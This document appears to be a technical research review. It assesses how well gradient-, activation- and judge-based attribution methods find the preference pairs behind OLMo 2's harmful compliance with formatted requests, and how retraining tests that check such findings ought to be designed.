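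The prompts may also help explain why formatting instructions act as a trigger, though this is untested. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether a text was in a model's training data, lists 65,792 prompts from this stage under the label "SFT IF", where "IF" probably stands for instruction following. If many of these prompts contain formatting instructions, and the chosen responses nearly always obey them, the model may have learned to answer requests that contain such instructions.

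### Three ways to rank the pairs

Both LESS and the activation-based score needed examples of the behaviour. Grok, a language model from xAI, wrote 8,000 harmful requests on 400 topics, and Xiao and Aranguri added one to three formatting instructions to each from a list of 12. They sampled 100 responses per prompt from the SFT and DPO models, with and without the added instructions, for a total of 3.2 million. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored every response for toxicity from 0 to 100. Xiao and Aranguri kept the 150 prompts for which only the DPO model with the added instructions scored above zero.

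To adapt LESS to DPO, they turned each of these prompts into a target pair, with a harmful response from the DPO model as the chosen response and a harmless one from the SFT model as the rejected response. They used the DPO loss for both the warm-up run and the gradients, and otherwise kept the original method's settings, including its Adam correction. They don't report whether the warm-up model had learned the behaviour.

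The activation-difference probe uses no gradients. Let $\bar a(x,y)$ be the SFT model's hidden state at one layer, averaged over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A training pair and a target prompt then each have a difference vector:

$$d=\bar a(x,y_w)-\bar a(x,y_l),\qquad b=\bar a(x,y_{\text{harmful}})-\bar a(x,y_{\text{harmless}})$$

The probe is the average of the 150 vectors $b$, and a pair's score is the cosine between this average and $d$. Suppose the hidden state has only two entries and the probe is (4, 3). If the hidden state averages (4, 5) over the chosen response and (1, 1) over the rejected one, then $d=(3,4)$ and the pair scores $24/25$, or 0.96. Swapping the pair's labels changes the score to exactly $-0.96$. LESS can lose this symmetry because of Adam. But like the simpler scores that Kowal and colleagues tested, the probe score doesn't account for how training on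 the pair would change the parameters.

Xiao and Aranguri chose the layer by adding the probe to the SFT model's hidden states and checking at which layer this made the model comply. At layer 20, harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% for requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed for requests without one. This is good evidence that the probe represents the specific behaviour rather than harmfulness in general. But Xiao and Aranguri ran the check on the same 120 prompts they later used to compare the methods, which gives the probe a small advantage over LESS. They also tried a variant, the vector bank, which scores a pair by its highest cosine with any of the 150 separate vectors.

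The language-model judge needs no examples of the behaviour. GPT-5-mini scored the toxicity of both responses in every pair, and the pair's score is the chosen response's toxicity minus the rejected one's. A second version of the judge also gave credit for following the prompt's instructions. GPT-5-mini also graded the retrained models, so the judge's ranking and the final measurement both depend on the same model's notion of harm.

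In each of the five pairs that the probe ranked highest, the chosen response complies and the rejected response refuses. One prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the others ask for crude or sexual comedy about real or fictional people. The five lowest-ranked pairs are labelled the other way round. Xiao and Aranguri describe the top pairs as often mislabelled, although people could reasonably disagree about the poem. Some of the lowest-ranked labels look more doubtful, such as one that marks a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme as the better response. A high score therefore shows that a pair favours compliance, and someone still has to judge whether the label is wrong.

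### Removing or swapping the highest-ranked pairs

The table shows the percentage of each retrained model's responses that were harmful. Each figure covers 12,000 responses, 100 for each of the 120 test prompts, and a response counts as harmful if GPT-5-mini scored it above 50. Of the responses from the model trained on the unmodified dataset, 7.63% were harmful.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
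|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation-difference probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Vector bank | 4.98 | 5.86 | 4.52 | 6.52 | 6.34 | 1.77 |
| Judge, toxicity | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
| Judge, toxicity and instructions | 3.17 | 3.52 | 4.25 | 7.42 | 6.27 | 2.53 |

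Removing the 3,000 pairs picked by either LESS or the judge, less than 1% of the dataset, roughly halved the behaviour. Removing 3,000 random pairs had little effect. The two lists must therefore have contained many of the pairs that caused the behaviour, and LESS found them in a real dataset with no planted source. However, the test measured only the effect of removing a whole list, and nobody has measured how many of the 3,000 pairs mattered.

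Xiao and Aranguri emphasise the results for 30,000 pairs, where the probe did best. Removing its top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping them reduced it by 78%. But LESS came within a quarter of a percentage point of the probe's best removal result with 12,000 pairs, and the second judge came almost as close with 3,000. An auditor usually wants the shortest list that accounts for the behaviour, and on the shortest list tested, only random selection did worse than the probe. Xiao and Aranguri concluded that asking the judge about instructions made its ranking worse, but that version did better in three of the six comparisons.

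### How much could be chance

The paper gives a 95% interval for each rate, such as 7.63% plus or minus 0.36 points for the baseline. Xiao and Aranguri describe these intervals as the result of resampling the prompts, but they look too narrow for that. If all 12,000 responses were independent, the margin for the baseline would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0763\times0.9237}{12{,}000}}\approx 0.48\ \text{points}$$

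Resampling prompts should give a wider interval than this, because compliance varies widely between prompts. If compliance rates had a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, the margin would be about 2.7 points. Comparisons between methods are more precise, since every model answered the same prompts.

The intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Each figure appears to come from a single retrained model, and a different random seed could give a different rate. The baseline and the three random-removal models give a rough estimate of this variation, since their training data are nearly identical. Their rates range from 6.67% to 8.18%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If other models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so gaps much below 2 points could easily be chance. Four models are too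 few to estimate the variation well, and it may be smaller when the rates are low.

By this standard, LESS and the judge clearly beat random removal at 3,000 pairs. The probe clearly beats LESS at 30,000 removals, and LESS clearly beats the probe at 12,000 swaps. The probe's advantage at 30,000 swaps (1.66% against 2.51%) and LESS's advantage at 3,000 removals are both too small to rely on.

Repeating the runs would have made these comparisons much more reliable, but it would have taken far more compute. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution scores, reports a removal test averaged over 50 random seeds. Within each seed, every model started from the same parameters and saw the data in the same order, so that only the removed example differed. The test took 2,550 training runs with a small version of GPT-2. For OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, even three seeds per result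 would have required about 120 DPO runs.

Grading errors by GPT-5-mini could also affect the rates. A human annotator agreed with it on 90.6% of 500 responses, half of which GPT-5-mini had marked as harmful. That is adequate for comparing models, but the lowest rates may not be accurate. If GPT-5-mini missed harm in 1% of the responses it marked as harmless, every rate in the table would be about a point too low.

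### Do gradient scores get worse at scale?

When Xiao and Aranguri removed more of the pairs that LESS had flagged, the harmful response rate fell from 3.75% to 3.10% and then rose to 5.78%. When they used the probe instead, the rate fell each time. They suggest that gradients measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes, and that this measure becomes noisy for pairs that have little in common with the target. They think activations reflect what the responses mean and stay reliable further down the list, so activation-based scores are better suited to large audits.

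Noise further down the list would not raise the rate, though. The list of 30,000 includes the 12,000 pairs whose removal had already brought the rate down to 3.10%. If the other 18,000 were effectively random, removing them as well should have left the rate at about 3%, because removing random pairs does very little. The toxicity judge's results follow this pattern, staying between 3.48% and 3.90% at all three sizes. Here the rate rose by 2.7 points, so the extra 18,000 pairs must on balance have been reducing the behaviour, unless one of the two training runs was unusual.

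The swapping results don't show LESS getting worse either. The behaviour's rate was 2.57% after swapping LESS's top 12,000 pairs and 2.51% after swapping its top 30,000. Random swaps also reduce the behaviour, which could have hidden a decline in LESS's performance, but going from 12,000 to 30,000 random swaps lowered the rate by only 0.2 points. The probe was less dependable here, since swapping its top 12,000 pairs left the rate at 6.33%, higher than after 12,000 random swaps.

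The vector bank is also an activation-based score, but it didn't improve steadily as the researchers removed more pairs. So the claim that activation-based scores hold up better at scale fits only one of the two, and only when the researchers removed pairs.

The rise at 30,000 has several possible explanations, all untested. It may be chance. The 2.7-point gap is large compared with the variation between the random-removal models, but one odd result among 40 training runs would not be surprising.

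Another possible explanation is Adam's running average, which can give a pair and its swapped version the same sign. The lower part of the LESS list may therefore include pairs whose chosen response refuses. Removing these pairs would bring back some of the behaviour. But swapping them would turn them into examples of compliance and should raise the rate even more, which didn't happen.

One possible explanation for both results is that the extra pairs were mostly harmless requests with formatting instructions. These pairs may have helped the model distinguish such requests from harmful ones, so removing them made it less careful. Swapping them would instead teach the model to disfavour answers that follow formatting instructions, which could also reduce harmful answers. If so, the swaps should make the model worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it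 scored 71.5 after the LESS swaps and 73.5 after random swaps, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some of this would be easy to check. Counting the refusals among the chosen responses ranked 12,001 to 30,000 would test the Adam explanation without training. Repeating the two LESS removals with new seeds would show whether the rise is real.

### What swapping does on its own

Random swaps lowered the harmful response rate to about 5%, while random removals hardly changed it. Each random swap trains the model on a reversed preference about an arbitrary subject, so random swaps weaken DPO training as a whole. Swapping 30,000 pairs reverses 7.9% of the labels, which leaves about 84% of the average push in each direction, by the same reasoning as for random errors in a target set. The model would then stay closer to the SFT model, which refuses these requests.

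Scores on other tests support this account. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, the SFT model scored 53.8%, the baseline DPO model 72.5%, and the model trained after 30,000 random swaps 68.5%. On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses safe requests, the corresponding rates were 14.4%, 6.8% and 10.8%. In both cases, the swaps moved the result partway back toward that of the SFT model. It is harder to explain why 12,000 random swaps, which leave about 94% of the push, reduced the harmful answers almost as much as 30,000 did, though chance may have contributed.

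Because random swaps also lowered the rate, swaps based on a ranking should be compared with them. At 30,000 pairs, the probe's rate was 78% below the baseline and 67% below the rate for random swaps. The corresponding reductions were 67% and 49% for LESS, and 51% and 25% for the toxicity judge.

For all five rankings, swapping 3,000 pairs reduced the behaviour less than removing them did. With LESS, the rate was 6.71% after swapping and 3.75% after removal. This is surprising, because a swap also trains the model in the opposite direction and so should have about twice the effect of a removal. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that it takes a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise in the rest. That could explain why swapping had a weak effect, but not why removal worked better. Chance is an unlikely reason, since the same thing happened with every ranking. At 30,000 pairs,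 swapping reduced the behaviour more than removal did for four of the five rankings.

### Removing whole source models

The dataset records which model wrote each response, so Xiao and Aranguri also used the rankings to look for models that contributed more than their share. For each model, they calculated the percentage of its chosen responses that were in the top 3,000. They then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest percentages, and retrained.

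| Ranking | Source models removed | Chosen responses from these models | Harmful response rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | InternLM-2.5-1.8B, InternLM-2.5-7B, Yi-6B, Yi-34B | 49,159 | 3.28% | 70.3% |
| Judge, toxicity | Yi-6B, Tulu-2-7B, Mistral-7B, MPT-7B | 32,099 | 3.03% | 72.9% |
| Probe | InternLM-2.5-7B, InternLM-2.5-20B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B | 99,004 | 2.33% | 72.1% |
| Vector bank | InternLM-2.5-7B, InternLM-2.5-20B, Gemma-2-27B, GPT-4o | 92,622 | 1.17% | 74.2% |

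The vector bank produced the lowest rate in the study, 1.17%, a reduction of 85%. For LESS, removing four source models worked about as well as removing its top 12,000 pairs, and much better than removing its top 30,000.

The rankings barely agree on which models were responsible. The probe and the vector bank share three models, as expected of two versions of the same method. LESS shares one model with each of the activation methods and a different one with the judge. The probe and the judge share none, even though removing either group reduced the behaviour by at least 60%. Two auditors who each used only one ranking could therefore have blamed completely different sets of four models, with some confidence and on equally good evidence.

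The differences between sources were also modest. If the top 3,000 pairs were spread evenly, they would include about 0.8% of each model's chosen responses. The highest share for any model was 1.87%, for InternLM-2.5-20B in the probe's ranking. The probe's four models together supplied 46% of the top 3,000 pairs, compared with 26% of the whole dataset.

These sizes make the comparison between rankings unfair. The probe's four models wrote about three times as many chosen responses as the judge's four. Every removal was also larger than the table shows, because it included pairs in which only the rejected response came from one of the models. Xiao and Aranguri don't report removing four randomly chosen models, so part of each reduction could come from dropping so many pairs. A general weakening of DPO probably doesn't explain the reductions, because the GSM8K scores stayed close to the baseline.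 But if the harmful pairs came from many models, removing any four large sources might have reduced the behaviour, which would also explain why such different lists all seemed to work.

### Side effects on other abilities

Removing pairs did little harm to the model's other abilities. With 30,000 pairs removed, GSM8K scores were between 71.8% and 72.9% for the three main rankings, against 72.5% for the baseline, and IFEval scores didn't fall. Swapping the labels in 30,000 pairs lowered GSM8K to between 68.2% and 69.4%, which undid about a fifth of the gain from DPO. Random swaps lowered the score just as much, so the loss comes from swapping many labels rather than from which pairs the rankings chose.

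Xiao and Aranguri also report slightly more refusals of safe requests after their interventions. The baseline's refusal rate on XSTest was 6.8%, and all 24 models retrained using the random ranking or one of the three main rankings had higher rates. Since this includes models that lost only random pairs, the baseline run's rate was probably low partly by chance. Removing 30,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.8%, and the three main rankings showed no clear increase over that, with rates between 8.4% and 9.2%.

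### What the rankings cost

Ranking all the pairs on an H100 processor took 12 hours (about $30) with the probe and 128 hours (about $320) with LESS. The toxicity judge cost about $500 in fees. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the probe is more than ten times cheaper than either alternative.

These figures exclude the search for target prompts, which both the probe and LESS needed. The judge scored both responses in each of 378,341 pairs, or about 757,000 responses, for $500. At the same price per response, scoring the 3.2 million responses in the search would have cost about $2,100, and the models also had to generate them. In their post, Xiao and Aranguri claim the saving only "once the probe is trained". For a single behaviour, the judge may therefore have been the cheapest of the three. The comparison changes if an auditor writes a few dozen target pairs by hand or plans to trace many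 behaviours, since a judge has to read the whole dataset again for each one.

### Evidence from other models and behaviours

Xiao and Aranguri traced only one behaviour this way, because each result requires a full DPO run. As of October 2026, nobody else seems to have published a repeat of their retraining test, but several related studies provide evidence about how far the results extend.

The most cautionary result comes from Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They studied SFT rather than DPO, using a reduced version of the training for OLMo 3 7B with about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an issue, using bold type, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples using EK-FAC (an approximate influence function), activation scores,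 a classifier trained on hidden states, and a language-model judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. This worked no better than removing random examples for most behaviours, with the exception of refusal.

They suspect that earlier training had already given the model most of these behaviours, and that SFT on almost any assistant data brings them out. Training only on coding problems produced most of the same behaviours, but it didn't increase refusals at all. Refusals returned when the coding data also included the examples that the judge and the classifier had ranked highest for refusal. If this is right, Xiao and Aranguri happened to choose a favourable case, because the behaviour they studied is also a change in when the model refuses. The same scores might fail on a behaviour that doesn't depend on any particular part of the preference data.

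Rosser and Lee also planted 6,000 examples of risky financial advice in a training set of 12,000. A model trained on the full set gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. They then used each method to remove half of the examples and retrained. EK-FAC removed 71% of the bad examples and lowered the rate to 12.2%, only slightly better than the 13.9% from random removal. An activation score removed 68% of them but lowered the rate to 6.1%. The judge removed 97% and eliminated the behaviour. These results support Xiao and Aranguri's preference for activations over gradients, although EK-FAC is a different gradient method from LESS, and SFT examples have no rejected response to subtract.

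Luo and colleagues found the opposite on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, when they compared several ways of choosing which SFT examples to rewrite. When the new responses trained the model to abstain less often, the examples chosen by a hidden-state probe had the larger effect early in training, but it faded. The effect of the examples chosen by influence functions lasted, and they produced the largest final decrease in abstention. Which kind of score works better seems to depend on the behaviour and on what the researcher does with the examples.

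Other results support the idea behind the activation-difference probe. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that OLMo 3's safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO without training a model, using activation differences between chosen and rejected responses, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This result is about the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't show that the differences identify the right individual pairs.

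Newer data has the same kind of labelling problem that Xiao and Aranguri found. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a study of Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3. DPO on these pairs again made models more likely to comply with some harmful requests, particularly those framed as fiction. Goodfire traced this to pairs in which the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. The accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), describes the method, which looks for concepts in a model's hidden states that distinguish chosen from rejected responses across the dataset. Aranguri is a co-author, and Goodfire sells a product built on this work, so the study isn't independent confirmation. However, Ai2 (2026), which made the dataset, repeats the finding in its own account of the work.

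## What to do with flagged pairs, and how to show that they were the cause

An auditor with a list of flagged pairs can delete them, swap their labels or rewrite their responses, and then retrain the model. A developer who only wants a better model can choose whichever works best. Showing that the pairs caused the behaviour takes more care, because swapping labels or rewriting responses also adds new training signal.

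### What each intervention tests

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 8% of the time, and retraining with the flagged labels swapped lowers the rate to 2%. If deleting the same pairs lowers it only to 7%, the original labels account for one point of the reduction and the reversed labels for the other five. In general, let $S$ be the flagged pairs, $S'$ their altered versions, and $\mathcal{R}$ the rest of the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. If $B$ is the rate of the behaviour after training, then

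$$B(\mathcal{D})-B(\mathcal{R}\cup S')=\big[B(\mathcal{D})-B(\mathcal{R})\big]+\big[B(\mathcal{R})-B(\mathcal{R}\cup S')\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of deleting the original pairs, which shows how much the behaviour depended on them. The second is the effect of adding the altered pairs to data without the originals. An auditor who runs only the swap measures the sum of the two effects.

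*RLTHF* (2025) describes a swap of this kind on human preference data. A reward model trained on the original labels scored the rejected response higher in 25% of Anthropic-HH pairs and 20% of TL;DR pairs, and the researchers swapped the labels on those pairs. DPO then scored 55.7 on Anthropic-HH, up from 51.0, and 60.2 on TL;DR, up from 59.4. The swaps seem to have improved the data, but the researchers compared only swapped and unswapped labels, so the original labels could have been harmful, or they could have been useless and the new ones helpful.

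Rewriting a response gives the auditor more control over the new training signal. Swapping the labels of the invented pair about a partner's private messages would train the model to refuse. Instead, the auditor could replace the chosen response, which complies, with a refusal that keeps to fifty words. Both responses would then refuse, so the pair would still teach the model to respect word limits but would have little effect on compliance. If the behaviour weakens after this change, the cause is more likely to be the loss of the compliance signal than new training to refuse.

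A rewrite that doesn't change the model's behaviour can also be informative. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from training documents, but the retrained model used bold as often as before. This fits their suspicion that the model had learned to use bold before fine-tuning, although it is a single experiment.

### Deleting and rewriting the same examples

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues published the most direct comparison of these interventions so far. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B on 64,000 examples from OLMo 2's SFT data. The main behaviour they targeted was abstention. They built the target set from 300 questions, most of which have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and had a language model write a short response declining to answer each one.

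They used EK-FAC to estimate how giving each training example more weight would change the probability of these target responses. They took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They call the top group "helpful" because its scores predict stronger abstention, and the bottom group "harmful" because its scores predict weaker abstention. One helpful example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its original response is a refusal.

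Luo and colleagues retrained the models after deleting a group, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses. They took each replacement from a fixed list of either 80 general statements of inability to answer or 20 statements of willingness to comply. They kept the order of the training data the same in every run and made the same changes to random groups. They tested the models on 1,800 questions from 18 datasets, and a language model judged whether each response abstained.

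Deleting flagged examples or doubling their weight did not reliably work better than doing the same to random examples, and some effects were the opposite of those predicted. The researchers also tried other weights, and 800 and 3,200 examples, but found no steady trend. When they rewrote responses instead, the effect generally grew with the number of examples. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced responses with statements that the model could not answer.

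| Model | Unmodified data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking beat rewriting random ones on all four models, though on Gemma the harmful group's advantage was only two points. Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. On OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% when the helpful group was rewritten and to 68% when the harmful group was.

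The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target. The table shows their results averaged over the five benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, where higher means safer. Training on the unmodified data gave 80.5%.

| Intervention | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 79.2% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
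| Double weight | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Rewritten as refusals | 84.9% | 81.8% | 79.7% |
| Rewritten as compliance | 45.5% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered the average by 1.3 points, while deleting random examples lowered it by 3.3. Rewriting responses as compliance caused the largest changes, but most of that effect did not depend on the ranking, since rewriting random examples lowered the average by almost 26 points. Rewriting the helpful group lowered it by 9 points more than that, and rewriting the harmful group did no better than rewriting random examples.

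Rewriting the helpful group as refusals also cut the model's score on XSTest from 51.6% to 25.2%, and rewriting the same group as compliance gave exactly the same score. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop after the refusal rewrite to the model refusing safe requests, but that can hardly explain why the compliance rewrite had the same effect.

### Responsible, or easy to redirect?

Luo and colleagues argue that influence scores identify examples where changing the response has an unusually large effect, and that deleting those examples does not exploit this. They conclude that weak results from deletion do not mean influence functions pick the wrong examples. They also note that rewriting does not test the influence estimate itself, which concerns only the weight of the original example.

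Another explanation is that the scores pick out examples that teach abstention well once rewritten, whether or not the originals taught the model anything. An unanswerable question is a good prompt to pair with a new abstention because it resembles the test questions. A random example might be an arithmetic problem, where the same response would teach less about when to abstain. If so, rewriting flagged examples would work better than rewriting random ones mainly because of the subject of the prompts.

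Several of the study's results support the rival reading. Rewriting the helpful group raised abstention on every model, by almost 21 points on Gemma, even though the original responses in this group were already encouraging abstention, according to the scores. On OLMo 2 1B, a ranking that ignored the sign of the influence score also did well, so an example's relevance to the behaviour may matter more than the direction in which it pushed. The sign was also unstable across models. Between 12.5% and 15.2% of Gemma's harmful group appeared in the other models' helpful groups, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

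The comparison with a simpler selector is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states to recognise unanswerable questions, then rewrote the responses in the 1,600 training examples that projected furthest along its direction. These examples had about as much effect as those chosen by influence functions when the new responses complied, but far less when the new responses abstained. The researchers suggest that many of the original responses already abstained, which left little to change. That would explain the result, but in terms of how much the responses could change rather than which examples taught the behaviour. It is also hard to reconcile with the gains from the helpful group, where at least some of the original responses also declined to answer.

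They also tried six other scores on OLMo 2 1B, including the dot product and cosine of gradients. When the new responses were abstentions, most of the six gave results much closer to random selection than influence functions did. So the success of rewriting with influence functions doesn't guarantee that it will work with a LESS-style score.

All of this evidence comes from SFT examples rather than preference pairs, where a rewrite could change either response. The failure of deletion also may not carry over to preference pairs, since deleting those that LESS flagged in the OLMo 2 preference data clearly beat random deletion. Still, other work has also found that influence scores can predict behaviour poorly. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation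 errors, incomplete convergence and the more basic problem that a change in the parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

Another possible reason why deleting 1,600 influential examples had so little effect is that the other 62,400 included enough examples that taught the same thing.

### Why individual scores do not add up

Suppose two near-identical preference pairs, P and Q, both favour compliance with the request about private messages. Each has a cosine of 0.95 with the target set, so both rank near the top. Training on the rest of the data alone would leave the model's log-odds of complying at −6, and each pair adds 12. The logistic function converts the log-odds into a compliance rate.

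| Training data | Log-odds of complying | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18 | 100.0% |
| Without P | 6 | 99.8% |
| Without Q | 6 | 99.8% |
| Without P and Q | −6 | 0.2% |

If two near-identical pairs cause the same behaviour, deleting either one may change almost nothing, even though deleting both ends the behaviour. An auditor who tested the pairs one at a time would then wrongly clear both. Under DPO, the remaining pair would also partly compensate for the deletion, because its margin would grow more slowly and it would keep a larger weight in the gradient for longer.

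*Data Shapley* (2019) defines the leave-one-out value of an example as the change in performance when that example is removed from the full dataset. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the data fall into several kinds and one example of a kind is enough to learn it. If every kind has at least two examples, every leave-one-out value is exactly zero. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the same effect with a small neural network. Removing one point from a cluster left the network's decision boundary unchanged, and only a point with no neighbours of its kind had a nonzero value.

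The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each example's contribution over every order in which the examples could be added. In the example above, P contributes almost the whole effect if it is added before Q and almost nothing if it is added after, so each pair gets about half the credit. But if a thousand near-identical pairs shared the effect, each would get a thousandth of the credit and look negligible again. Computing exact Shapley values also requires training on an enormous number of subsets, which is infeasible for DPO on a large model.

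Adding up single-example effects can go wrong even in linear regression, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. Suppose the data contain $c$ copies of a point, each with leverage $h$, a measure of how strongly the point's own label affects the model's prediction for it. Then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

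With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is $2\times0.6/0.2=6$, so removing both has six times the effect of removing one, which is three times what doubling would predict. Interactions can also make the combined effect smaller. Removing either of two points may change a prediction in the same direction, yet removing both may change it less than removing one of them.

The most influential set of examples may not include the most influential single example. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a five-point regression in which the most influential set of three excludes the most influential single point. They found an efficient exact method for some regression problems, but nothing comparable exists for DPO. Checking every set is impractical, since they estimate that trying all sets of ten from a hundred points would take about 200 days at a millionth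 of a second per set.

Gradient-similarity scores and ordinary influence functions can be summed across examples only because they are first-order approximations. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a second-order term for each pair of examples. In data selection, this term penalises candidates whose effects overlap with those of examples already chosen. In tests that removed groups of similar examples and retrained the model, the new method ranked the groups' true effects better than the ordinary influence function did on all six combinations of a dataset and a small model. TracIn and TRAK did about as well as the ordinary influence function.

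The same researchers then selected 5% of the LESS pool to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over seven tasks and five seeds, their method scored 66.9, random selection 63.0, LESS 61.2 and the ordinary influence function 57.3. The average exaggerates LESS's weakness, because much of its deficit comes from one multiple-choice mathematics test, where it scored 8.8% against 24.7% for random selection. On the other six tasks, LESS averaged slightly above random selection.

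Auditors should delete pairs in groups. They can cluster the flagged pairs by the cosine similarity between their gradients, look for near-duplicates that scored below the cut-off, and remove each cluster whole. If the cut-off leaves half of a cluster in the dataset, retraining may not change the behaviour, even though the flagged half was enough to produce it on its own.

### Designing the retraining test

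The basic test compares a model trained without the flagged pairs with one trained without an equal number of random pairs. Rosser and Lee's results show why the random control matters. As they removed more of the documents that a language-model judge associated with presenting both sides of an issue, the behaviour steadily declined, but it declined just as much when they removed random documents.

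Random pairs are still a weak control because the score may reflect only the topic. The auditor should also test removing a topic-matched set, made up of one unflagged pair for each flagged pair, with a similar prompt, similar response lengths and, where possible, the same source models. If both removals reduce the behaviour equally, the auditor has found a relevant region of the dataset but has not shown which pairs in it were responsible. It is best to match on the prompt without looking at which response won, because removing a control set made entirely of pairs that favour refusal could strengthen the behaviour, which would make the flagged set look better by comparison.

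Each condition needs several training runs. In the OLMo 2 study by Xiao and Aranguri, rates from four nearly equivalent models had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If that figure is typical, the difference between two conditions with four runs each has a standard error of

$$0.7\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{4}}\approx0.5\ \text{points}$$

so a true difference of one point would only just stand out. Using the same set of seeds in every condition makes the comparison more precise. The auditor should draw a new random set for each seed, or an unlucky draw could affect the whole control. With flagged, random and matched removals at two sizes, plus the full dataset, four seeds would mean 28 training runs.

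Testing the removal of different numbers of flagged pairs helps to distinguish a wrong list from one that is too short. If the list is good and the pairs are not redundant, the behaviour should fall quickly as more pairs are removed, then level off once few responsible pairs remain. If the pairs are redundant, the behaviour may hardly change until the last members of a cluster are removed. Choosing the numbers in advance prevents the auditor from reporting only the one that worked.

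The test prompts should be separate from the target set, and the auditor shouldn't select them based on whether the original model misbehaved on them. Some of that misbehaviour will have been specific to one training run, so a new model would probably do better on those prompts even with the same data. For the same reason, the baseline should be the average of new runs on the full dataset rather than the released model. Prompts that test for the behaviour in different words, or on subjects absent from the target set, help to show whether the change is general.

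A capability check guards against mistaking a failed training run for a successful deletion. One of Rosser and Lee's filtered models seemed to have lost much of its habit of citing ethical frameworks. But it scored like the model before fine-tuning on every other behaviour, so the training run had apparently gone wrong. The check also needs a random control. In Luo and colleagues' study, rewriting influential examples as abstentions lowered OLMo 2 1B's GSM8K score from 38.7% to 36.2%, but rewriting random examples lowered it further, to 35.5%.

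Finally, the auditor can run the test in reverse by adding the flagged pairs to a preference dataset that doesn't produce the behaviour. The auditor has to confirm this first by training on that dataset alone. Replacing some of its pairs with the flagged ones keeps the length of training the same, and random and topic-matched additions serve as controls.

The reverse test can detect causes that deletion misses. In the example with two near-identical pairs, adding only P to the rest of the data raises compliance from 0.2% to 99.8%, although deleting P from the full dataset has almost no effect. If both tests succeed, the flagged pairs can teach the behaviour and the original model depended on them. If only addition succeeds, other data probably taught the behaviour too. If only deletion succeeds, that suggests the pairs work only in combination with others in the original dataset.

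The scores are a poor guide to how large the increase should be. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) notes that summed influence scores tend to overestimate the effect of adding a group. An increase smaller than the scores predict therefore doesn't rule out the pairs as the cause, as long as it is clearly larger than the increase in both controls.
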